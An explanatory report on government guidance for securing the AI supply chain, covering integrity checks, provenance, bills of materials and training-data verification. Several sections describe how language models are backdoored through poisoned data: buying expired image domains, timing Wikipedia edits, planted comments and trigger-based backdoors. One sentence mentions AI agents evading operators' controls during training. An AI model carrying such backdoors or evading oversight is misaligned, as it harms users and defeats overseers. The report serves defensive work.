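# Government and standards guidance on securing the AI supply chain: provenance, integrity checks and behavioural monitoring

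## What the AI supply chain is and who issues guidance on it

The AI supply chain is the data, models, software, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system, together with the parties that supply them. Organisations rarely produce all of these themselves. They download models that other companies trained, gather datasets from public websites, install free software libraries and rent computing power, and any of these can be damaged, mislabelled or deliberately altered. Since 2023, national security agencies and standards bodies have issued guidance on how to check these components. Most of it is advice rather than law, and much of it applies older software security practices that were not designed for AI.

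### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft its discharge letters. Its staff download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The staff then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few thousand of the hospital's old letters. Finally, they connect it to a hosted service that turns doctors' dictation into text, which another company runs on its own computers and sells over the internet.

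The government guidance that deals most directly with arrangements like this comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, and partner agencies in seven other countries. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes one edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The eight agencies divide the supply chain into five components, all of which the hospital has: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

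The hospital's model depends on both the letters used to fine-tune it and the data used to train the original model. The hospital knows its own letters well, but they are confidential, and gathering them in one place for fine-tuning makes them a more attractive target for theft. The developer chose the original training data and may never have described it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm F5 Labs, who studied Chinese open-weight models, found that developers usually do not disclose their training data.

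The model is a file of weights plus whatever comes packaged with it, such as settings or a script that prepares the input. The copy the hospital found may not be the developer's own. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper that Help Net Security reports on, warn that someone may have modified or repackaged an open-weight model before an organisation obtains it. They also say that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. The hospital's own fine-tuning can have this effect too.

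The agencies use "software" to mean the frameworks and libraries that people use to train and run models. Each library tends to bring in others, and familiar attacks still work, such as typosquatting, where an attacker publishes a package under a name one typo away from that of a popular one. Infrastructure and hardware means mostly graphics processors or specialised AI chips, with their drivers and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device). The agencies regard most of the risks at this level as common to any computer system, and they give it about a page.

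The dictation company is a third-party service. Such services range from storing a customer's data to building and managing the whole AI system. This component differs from the others because the hospital never receives a model file, so it has nothing to verify or scan. It has only the vendor's documents, a contract and whatever it can observe from outside. The agencies also warn that when two organisations split duties, there may be tasks that neither does. However, vendors of hosted models frequently supply guardrails and security monitoring along with the model. Open-weight models often come without these, so the hospital has to provide them itself for the model it downloaded.

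### Why a genuine file can still be a bad one

Programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program, and other programmers can read them. If the program is malicious, a scanner can look for the malicious instructions. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will respond to an untested input. This is a difference of degree, since compiled programs are also hard to read and people have long hidden things in them. But it means that a model file can come from the company named as its source, contain no malicious code, and still produce harmful output when a particular input triggers it.

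An attacker can bring this about through the training data or through the model. Data poisoning means making malicious changes to training data so as to alter the model that results. Model poisoning means changing the model directly, usually its weights. The eight-nation guidance sorts model poisoning by effect, and the hospital's letters show how differently the effects would look from inside:

- Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general. The letters would deteriorate and somebody would complain.
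- Targeted poisoning adds bias or damages performance on one category. The model might handle everything well except letters about one group of patients.
- Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Every letter would be fine until one included a certain phrase, and then the model might leave out an allergy.

Poisoned data can produce the same kind of triggered response, so an attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the finished model. Planting one does not take much money either. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor.

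The standard defence against tampering starts with a hash, a short, fixed-length value computed from a file with a public formula. The common formula SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file holds a page of text or many gigabytes of weights, and changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different hash. If the developer publishes the hash and the hospital computes the same value from its download, the two files are for all practical purposes identical. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. To address this, the developer can create a digital signature by combining the hash with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since.

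Neither check can detect changes made before signing. In their passage on data, the eight agencies acknowledge that such methods test integrity only against the source and miss any change made before publication. If someone poisoned the developer's training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a poisoned model and the hospital's check will succeed.

Provenance would fill this gap. It is the record of where an artefact came from, who made it and what they did to it. An artefact is any file or set of files that one party passes to another, such as weights, a dataset or a software package. For the hospital's finished model, a full record would list the original model, the datasets behind it, the letters and the fine-tuning run. People also use the word in a narrower sense. When Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", they mean using a signature to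 confirm that a file matches the one its developer published. The eight agencies mean tracking that shows every change to a dataset from its creation onward, and they describe the methods as still in development.

This raises three separate questions: whether the file is the one the supplier released, what went into it, and how it behaves. Hashes and signatures help answer the first, provenance records the second, and testing and monitoring the third, but answering one does not answer the others. A copy that somebody altered and uploaded again will fail a signature check even if it passes every test the hospital can think of. As Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature, in turn, does not establish how an artefact behaves, so a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data will pass the signature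 check. Its provenance record may list the poisoned dataset without anyone knowing that it is poisoned, and tests will expose the backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger.

The answers go out of date as soon as the hospital fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file has a new hash and the developer's signature no longer covers it. The hospital is then also a supplier, at least to its own wards.

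### The documents and their signatories

Many of the agencies involved are their countries' intelligence services or parts of them. Usually one agency leads on a text and others put their names to it, a practice they call co-sealing. The seals show who endorses the advice but give little information about who wrote it.

The series begins with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in November 2023 for the makers of AI systems. In its announcement, CISA (2023) stressed "secure by design", the principle that developers should build security into a product from the start. Five months later the US National Security Agency (NSA) released *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations in roughly the hospital's position. It covers systems that someone else developed,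 and CISA announced it in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which later served as the starting point for a European standard. In May the NSA and five partners published *AI Data Security*. NSA (2025) described data as a vital element of the AI supply chain and named three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change in data that no attacker causes. Its intended readers were the owners and administrators of systems in the US Department of Defense, national security networks and the companies that supply them.

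Guidance on the AI supply chain as a whole dates from October 2025, when ASD alone published the first edition of what became the eight-nation guidance. In December, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, completed EN 304 223, its standard on baseline cyber security for AI models and systems. ASD published the revised guidance with seven new partners the following March; NCSC-NZ's page for *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) gives the date as 6 March.

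The two newest documents in the series cover the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum that an SBOM for an AI system should contain, building on a shorter statement of June 2025. Italy and Germany led the work, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* dates publication to 12 May. In July a larger group under CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced the US government's 2021 minimum for software in general. It applies to AI software too and mentions the G7 text in a footnote. However, it leaves any additional AI elements out of scope, so an organisation that wants a full inventory of an AI system needs both documents.

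| Document | Date | Issuer and signatories | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | November 2023 | UK NCSC and CISA; 23 co-sealing organisations | Developers of AI systems |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | NSA, with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that run AI systems others developed |
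| *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | January 2025 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| *AI Data Security* | 22 May 2025 | NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that use AI or plan to, above all in US defence |
| Eight-nation guidance | October 2025; revised March 2026 | ASD; from the revision on, also agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (NSA) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
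| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | ETSI | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* | 12 May 2026 | Agencies of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Commission | AI developers and deployers |
| *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials* | 29 July 2026 | CISA and 17 partner bodies, from 14 countries in all; none from the UK | Organisations that produce, buy or operate software |

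The NSA is the only US agency that signed the eight-nation guidance; CISA did not. Canada signed the 2024 guidance on deployment but not the data sheet published a year later. None of the announcements includes a reason for these absences, and a missing signature is not enough to infer a disagreement.

Since August 2026, agencies have published guidance on related subjects. In mid-October, the NSA, CISA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, systems that act by themselves, evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. That month, agencies from five countries also published advice on managing the consumption of tokens, the units of text by which hosted AI services usually bill customers and limit their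 usage. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026), the agencies recommend spreading work across several providers so that an outage at one does not stop it. This advice would matter to our hospital if its dictation service ran out of quota during a night shift. On 1 May, the five countries had already published joint guidance on agents, which A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises.

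Some of the names used to search for the American documents have changed. A recent executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which issued the 2024 and 2025 guidance, now appears in NSA (2026) as the Super Intelligence Security Center.

### What changed in March 2026

The change log published with the Australian Signals Directorate's revised guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists four new sections. They cover assessing the integrity of the supply chain, revising an organisation's risk management, quarantining and testing outside data before use, and testing model performance. The log describes most of the other changes as clarifications or improved explanations.

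The log slightly understates how much changed from the first edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). The revised text tells organisations to require and maintain a bill of materials for AI, which the October text had described only as an emerging idea. It also adds a recommendation, not listed in the log, to keep a model registry, which is a list of the exact model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. The change to the passage on security tools is logged as improved explanation, but it reads more like a withdrawn endorsement. In October, ASD had written that scanners for malware hidden inside models had proven effective against certain methods. The eight agencies dropped that sentence and told users to judge the tools for themselves.

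According to ASD's first edition, published in October, around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported direct breaches of their AI systems, and around 25% had fallen victim to data poisoning. The revision also replaced these figures with "the majority", "several" and "several". Neither the log nor the revised text explains why. The percentages can't be attributed to all eight agencies, because seven of them never signed a text that contained them.

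### The attack taxonomy behind the guidance

The eight-nation guidance runs to sixteen pages and gives most attacks a paragraph or two. For more detail, the agencies refer technical staff to a NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from March 2025. It classifies attacks on machine learning and gives them agreed names and definitions, so that a customer's security staff and a vendor's engineers mean the same thing by "backdoor". NIST separates attacks on predictive systems, which sort or score things (as a spam filter does), from attacks on generative ones. It then classifies the attacks by the stage of learning at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

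Each class has a code whose first digits show its broad family. Codes beginning NISTAML.01 cover attempts to make a system useless, .02 attempts to make it give wrong outputs, .03 attacks on privacy, .04 misuse by people trying to get round its restrictions, and .05 attacks through the supply chain. The eight-nation guidance lists codes under each risk to data and models. Model poisoning has three (.011, .026 and .051) because tampering can wreck a model or quietly mislead its users, and can also come through a supplier. Data poisoning has five, from the first two families. Attacks that extract training data, such as patients' letters used to train a hospital's model, fall under .03.

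The agencies also map the guidance as a whole to ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI from the American non-profit MITRE, where "AI Supply Chain Compromise" is a single entry. NIST's codes are more specific, but they apply only to deliberate attacks. Low-quality or biased data has no code in the guidance because nobody intends it, even though it could harm as many patients as a poisoned dataset. The agencies don't attach codes to the risks they describe in software libraries, hardware or third-party services either. They give ordinary cyber security advice for those. The hospital could therefore use NIST's codes to describe tampering with its model weights, but not the dictation company's careless handling of passwords.

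## Tracing and checking training data

The hospital still has the originals of its own discharge letters, but it cannot vouch for the text its model's developer collected from the web. The eight-nation guidance covers data verification in two short paragraphs and refers readers to *AI Data Security* (2025) for more detail. *AI Data Security*, an information sheet from NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, has separate advice for curators, who assemble and publish datasets, and for data consumers, who build or run AI systems with data they did not produce.

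### From the list to the training run

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and users have to download the images themselves. The sheet asks the curator to compute a hash of each file when adding it to the list and to publish the hash beside the address. The user's download program then recomputes the hash and discards any file that doesn't match.

Before taking the data into its systems, the consumer should check it for malicious or inaccurate material and then digitally sign the whole dataset, so that any later change can be detected. Anyone who then revises the data should sign the revision, using a method expected to withstand quantum computers. For example, if a clerk at our hospital removes the patients' names from the letters, the clerk signs the new version.

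Signatures on individual versions would not reveal that someone had removed a version, so the agencies also want an append-only record of changes, which people can add to but not rewrite. Usually, each entry in such a record includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every hash that follows. If an engineer crops an image, they add the cropped copy as a new entry with a note of what changed, and the original stays. The agencies accept that an organisation may need to delete material that is no longer relevant, but they don't explain how to do this in a record that forbids deletion.

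Finally, the consumer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the consumer should abort the run and audit the database for modified data. This is the vaguest step. A certificate ordinarily ties a public key to a named owner, so verifying it would show who owns the database but not whether its contents are intact. The agencies presumably mean a signature over the contents as well, since otherwise a failed check would be no reason to look for modified data. They name no file format or tool for any of this, so an engineer would have to choose them.

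### Buying the addresses on a list

The sheet describes two attacks on very large datasets, both from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines how an attacker would get bad examples into a dataset, a question that hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had skipped.

The researchers' first method was to buy expired web domains. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it, but the dataset's list still points to the old address. An attacker who buys the domain can put a different picture at that address for people to download. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one picture and later users receive another. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose.

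In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images each. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners (2025) cite $60 as the low end and say effective poisoning often costs roughly $1,000.

The researchers needed to poison less than 0.01% of the dataset. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they selected 1,000 captions, 0.00025% of the total, whose images were hosted on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000, and replaced those images. An image-recognition model trained on the altered data mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

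The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone was still downloading them. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers found no evidence that anybody had used the method. They searched two datasets for domains that had both a new owner and changed images. LAION-400M had none, and the other dataset had one, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. This makes a case study in the eight-nation guidance puzzling. In NCSC-NZ's edition, it links to the sheet as having "confirmed" that attackers already poison the data used to train AI. But the sheet describes no real cases and calls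 the two attacks viable threats, which is a weaker claim.

### What a hash check throws away

Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely if curators publish them and downloaders check them. Only two of the ten datasets in the original study came with hashes of the image files, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. After the researchers warned the curators, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added an option to check hashes to the most widely used download tool. Three datasets that appeared after the study's first release still came without hashes.

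The drawback of the check is easiest to see with Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million addresses. About 1% of the images, or 34,000, were on expired domains when the researchers looked. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on the domains that offer the most images for the money, which buys control of at least 0.08% of the list, or about 2,600 images, and replaces all of them. The other numbers in the table come from Carlini and colleagues, who downloaded the list again in 2023 and compared it with the original files.

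| Images | Number | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2018 list | 3,300,000 | |
| No longer online | about 400,000 | Nothing to check |
| Online and identical | 1,100,000 | Kept |
| Online but changed | 1,800,000 | Discarded |
| Replaced by our attacker | about 2,600 | Discarded |

The check catches every poisoned image, but it also discards 1.8 million others that appeared harmless. Website owners may have resized these images, compressed them again or uploaded sharper copies. The check discards nearly 700 of them for each poisoned image and leaves the user with a third of the list. I expect many users would switch it off as a result.

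The agencies tell downloaders to discard every mismatch, but do not mention that this also discards images with harmless changes. A perceptual hash, which is computed from how an image looks rather than from its exact bytes, would accept most of these changes, and COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the perceptual hash of the original. The sheet also asks curators to periodically download the images on their own lists again and remove or flag any that have changed. With 1.8 million changed files, someone would have to inspect them all or rely on an automatic comparison that an attacker could fool in the same way. Curators could avoid the problem by storing and distributing the images directly, but they publish lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

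### Editing Wikipedia at the right minute

The second attack doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes. But nobody corrects a snapshot after publication, so a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is made stays in it permanently. An attacker who knows when that will happen can edit just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning.

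The time when an article would be copied was easy to predict. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the copying takes nearly a day, running through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article copied seven hours after the start last time will be copied about seven hours after the start this time. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

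The sheet's figure of "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia is an estimate of how much an attacker could poison. For each article, the researchers took the probability that no editor would have undone the attacker's change before the copy, or 0 if the change came too late to be copied. They averaged these values over all the articles and looked for the timing that gave the highest average, which was 0.065.

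The agencies write that the analysis "demonstrated" this, but the researchers did not edit any articles. They assumed that Wikipedia would not limit the attacker's editing speed or block the attacker's IP addresses, and expected that such measures would lower the figure in a real attack. They also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, and more attempts could raise the figure. Many smaller Wikipedias appeared more vulnerable than the English one. Across 35 other languages, the median figure was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

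A hash check can't detect this poisoning, because the poisoned snapshot is the genuine one. Most of the defences in the sheet are for whoever makes the snapshot. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of a day. The researchers calculate that this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit, assuming vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and copying is spread over 24 hours. Or Wikipedia could hold each copy back for review before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps against an edit that looks fine to a human reviewer. The agencies advise consumers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but they don't name such a party.

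### Pages with no earlier version

Most of the text used to train language models comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies whatever it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

A hash check compares a file with an earlier version of it. For a newly crawled page, the crawler's copy is the earliest version anyone has, so hashing it can't show whether someone poisoned the page before the crawl. A difference from an older crawl is weak evidence of poisoning, because pages often change for ordinary reasons.

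In this situation, NSA, CISA, FBI and partners fall back on recommending that consumers of crawled data rely on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The idea comes from Carlini and colleagues, who suggested it as a possibility and left the details to future work. The agencies cite no test of it in the sheet.

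The rule depends on an attacker not being able to write on many sites. That may be reasonable for images, because the attacker would have to control many domains. It looks much weaker for text, because millions of pages let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would survive into training data. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of the crawled pages it sampled. When planted text replaced the real comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

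At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. They posted nothing on real websites, some of which would surely have blocked the bots. They also used only one set of filters, the one used to build Dolma 3.

Graf and colleagues did not test a consensus rule, but such a rule would treat a comment as well attested if a bot had posted it on thousands of unrelated sites. It would also reject true and useful material that appears in only one place, such as a specialist's account of a rare disease. Using the rule would complicate the sheet's own advice to remove duplicates from training data, because a developer would have to count the repetitions before deleting them.

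The researchers propose looking at who could have written the text. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and treat comments that appear between two crawls as higher risk. This seems more promising than counting sites, though nobody has shown how well it works. The agencies themselves have little faith in consensus, and advise organisations that cannot examine crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

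### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning in language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random.

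Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. They compared outputs with and without the trigger and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly broken text.

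The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The result held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. By comparison, 6.5% of the English Wikipedia would be several hundred thousand articles.

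The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage our hospital carries out itself. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

This result has limits, partly because gibberish is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, and that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining, the long first stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a raw model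 into an assistant. They describe earlier findings on that point as inconclusive.

Later work has partly addressed this gap. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning on clean examples. Small models kept more of the effect than large ones. This was a general bias with no trigger, however, and a hidden backdoor may last longer because ordinary training examples never activate it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) examined the harder question of whether poisoned web text can make an agent carry out a harmful action even after it has completed all its training.

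### Outnumbering the poison, or removing it

These results cast doubt on the sheet's advice to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them, provided that the poisoned samples are few. In the experiment, only 250 documents were poisoned, yet more than 20 times as much clean text did not remove their effect. The agencies published the sheet five months before the experiment, so they could not have known this. The eight-nation guidance of March 2026 doesn't include the advice among its measures for data.

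The agencies suggest getting more data through augmentation, which means making slightly varied copies of existing samples. If the developer doesn't know which samples are poisoned, augmentation will copy those too. The poisoned share stays the same, but the number of poisoned samples, which seems to be what matters for backdoors, goes up.

The advice still has some use, because backdoors are not the only kind of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. The damage follows an approximate power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and stage of training. The share does matter for this kind of damage, so diluting the poison reduces it. More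 clean data should therefore help against availability poisoning, as described in the first section, but do little against a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text only. The speed varied with how they had planted the backdoor. Clean data may therefore work better after the poison than mixed in with it. A developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't easily put the clean data after it, but a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean letters is doing something similar on a small scale. Relying on this to remove a backdoor would be unwise, because a few thousand letters are very little training.

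To remove poisoned data, the agencies recommend data sanitisation, which means filtering, sampling and normalising the data (putting it into a consistent form) before every training or fine-tuning run. They also recommend programs that look for statistically unusual samples. These checks should catch the documents in the 250-document experiment, because random tokens look nothing like language. They are less likely to catch a fluent paragraph containing a false claim. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite training text, a common way to clean it, the rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Searching the data for suspicious triggers may also fail, because other researchers have planted backdoors whose trigger never appears in the training data.

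Both sets of agencies also suggest ensembles, in which a developer trains several models on different parts of the data and compares their answers. If all the poisoned documents are in one part, the model trained on it will stand out. If they are spread evenly over ten parts, the attacker would need about 2,500 of them instead of 250 to reach every model, assuming the threshold holds for each. That makes the attack harder, but only modestly so for somebody with a commenting bot, and the developer has to train ten models. The agencies call filtering at the scale of the web a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

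### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed record attached to a media file. It can list the file's origin, the edits people made and the tools they used. For example, a photographer's software could sign a statement together with the hash of the picture, and an editor who crops the picture could add a second signed statement. The eight agencies cite content credentials as a working example of provenance tracking.

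Credentials of this kind would help with the 1.8 million changed images, because they could show that a website's owner had only resized a file, while a plain hash can only show that the file is different. But this works only for files that have credentials. The older image lists point to millions of pictures made before the technique existed, so missing credentials can't count as evidence of tampering.

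A credential also does not show that the content is true, as the agencies point out. An attacker can make a misleading picture, sign it and publish it with a valid record of its origin, so the consumer still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

### What a supplier could truthfully certify

Most organisations can't inspect a developer's training data, so NSA, CISA, FBI and partners want the developer to vouch for it. Their guidance words this request differently in three places. It says developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. Consumers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's "systems" are free from known compromised data. Curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or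 inaccurate material at all when it was published.

No curator of a web-scale dataset could honestly sign the last of these, because nobody has read all the billions of items in such a dataset and some are bound to be wrong. The phrase "to the best of their ability" softens the promise but also makes it unclear what the curator is promising.

The two versions with "known" have the opposite fault. A developer who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign, while one who looks carefully may find some and have to deal with it before signing. A customer who compares suppliers by whether they hold the certificate would therefore learn nothing about how carefully they checked, and might even favour the careless one. The agencies don't define "compromised" or specify whose knowledge counts, and the sheet has no shared list of poisoned datasets for suppliers to check against.

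Elsewhere in the same document they ask for something better. Ideally, they write, curators and model providers should attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A supplier can truthfully make statements of that kind, because they concern what it did and not what the data contain. Our hospital could ask the developer of its model to sign statements like these:

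- which sources it used and when it collected them, which could also go into an inventory of the system's components
- for which sources it had hashes from the curator, how many files failed the check and what happened to them
- which filters it ran, and what share of deliberately planted test samples they caught
- that the data used in the training run match the data it signed on arrival, apart from the changes in its record
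- that it will tell customers if it later learns that a source was poisoned

Carlini and colleagues' search for earlier attacks is a good model for such a statement. They reported which datasets they examined, what they counted as a sign of an attack and what they found, so a reader can work out what the search would have missed, such as an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

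## Bills of materials for AI systems

The agencies want suppliers to put such statements in a software bill of materials (SBOM), so that a customer's software can find them. An SBOM that also covers models and datasets is called an SBOM for AI, or an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

### When a component turns out to be faulty

Suppose the hospital buys a program for displaying the drafted letters, and the vendor supplies an SBOM. The SBOM lists each component's producer, name, version and at least one identifier, such as a package URL (a standard string that software can look up in databases). The list is nested because components contain other components. For example, the program might include a library for running models, which includes a library for unpacking compressed files.

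Some months later, a researcher reports a security flaw in the unpacking library. The hospital's staff search their SBOMs for the library's identifier and find the faulty version two levels down in the letter program. Without an SBOM, they would have to ask every vendor, and some vendors might not know. They then look for an advisory from the program's vendor, for example in the VEX format, stating whether the flaw affects the program. The vendor may say that the program never uses the faulty part of the library, or that a fix is coming. CISA and its partners write that SBOMs make this response significantly faster, but give no measurements.

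If none of an organisation's SBOMs lists a flawed library, its staff should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. An incomplete SBOM is dangerous because staff may wrongly conclude that they are unaffected.

### The general minimum of July 2026

In July 2026, CISA and its partners set a minimum of 17 data fields for SBOMs for all software, ten of them new since 2021. Seven of the new fields describe the SBOM itself: its version, its author's signature, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development at which the tool ran. The other three give each component's licence, its hash and the algorithm that produced the hash.

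The agencies also tightened the rule on missing information. An SBOM author who leaves out required information must now say whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld, and a customer may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

Two of the agencies' general rules work poorly for AI models. An SBOM may leave out files that contain no code, so its author could list all of the hospital's software and omit the model's weights. The agencies also define a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A fully fine-tuned model runs without the original model, so this definition leaves out the original, which is the most important fact about where the fine-tuned model came from.

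### The fifty elements of the G7 list

The G7 list fills much of this gap. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, presents it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted the list's elements into seven clusters and intended them to supplement the minimum elements for SBOMs in general.

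| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when and with what tool; the author's signature; how components relate |
| System | 9 | Name, producer, version and components; data flows; use of customers' data; intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version and producer; hash; description and lineage; training; licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Name, content and identifier; hash; provenance; sensitivity; statistics; licence |
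| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, the producer's security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks; operating figures such as uptime |

Only a few of the fifty elements deal with provenance and integrity. The author's signature covers the inventory, not the model, and the author may be a customer or consultant who had no part in making the model. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the inventory is accurate. CISA and its partners treat accuracy and completeness as separate matters, outside the scope of their minimum elements.

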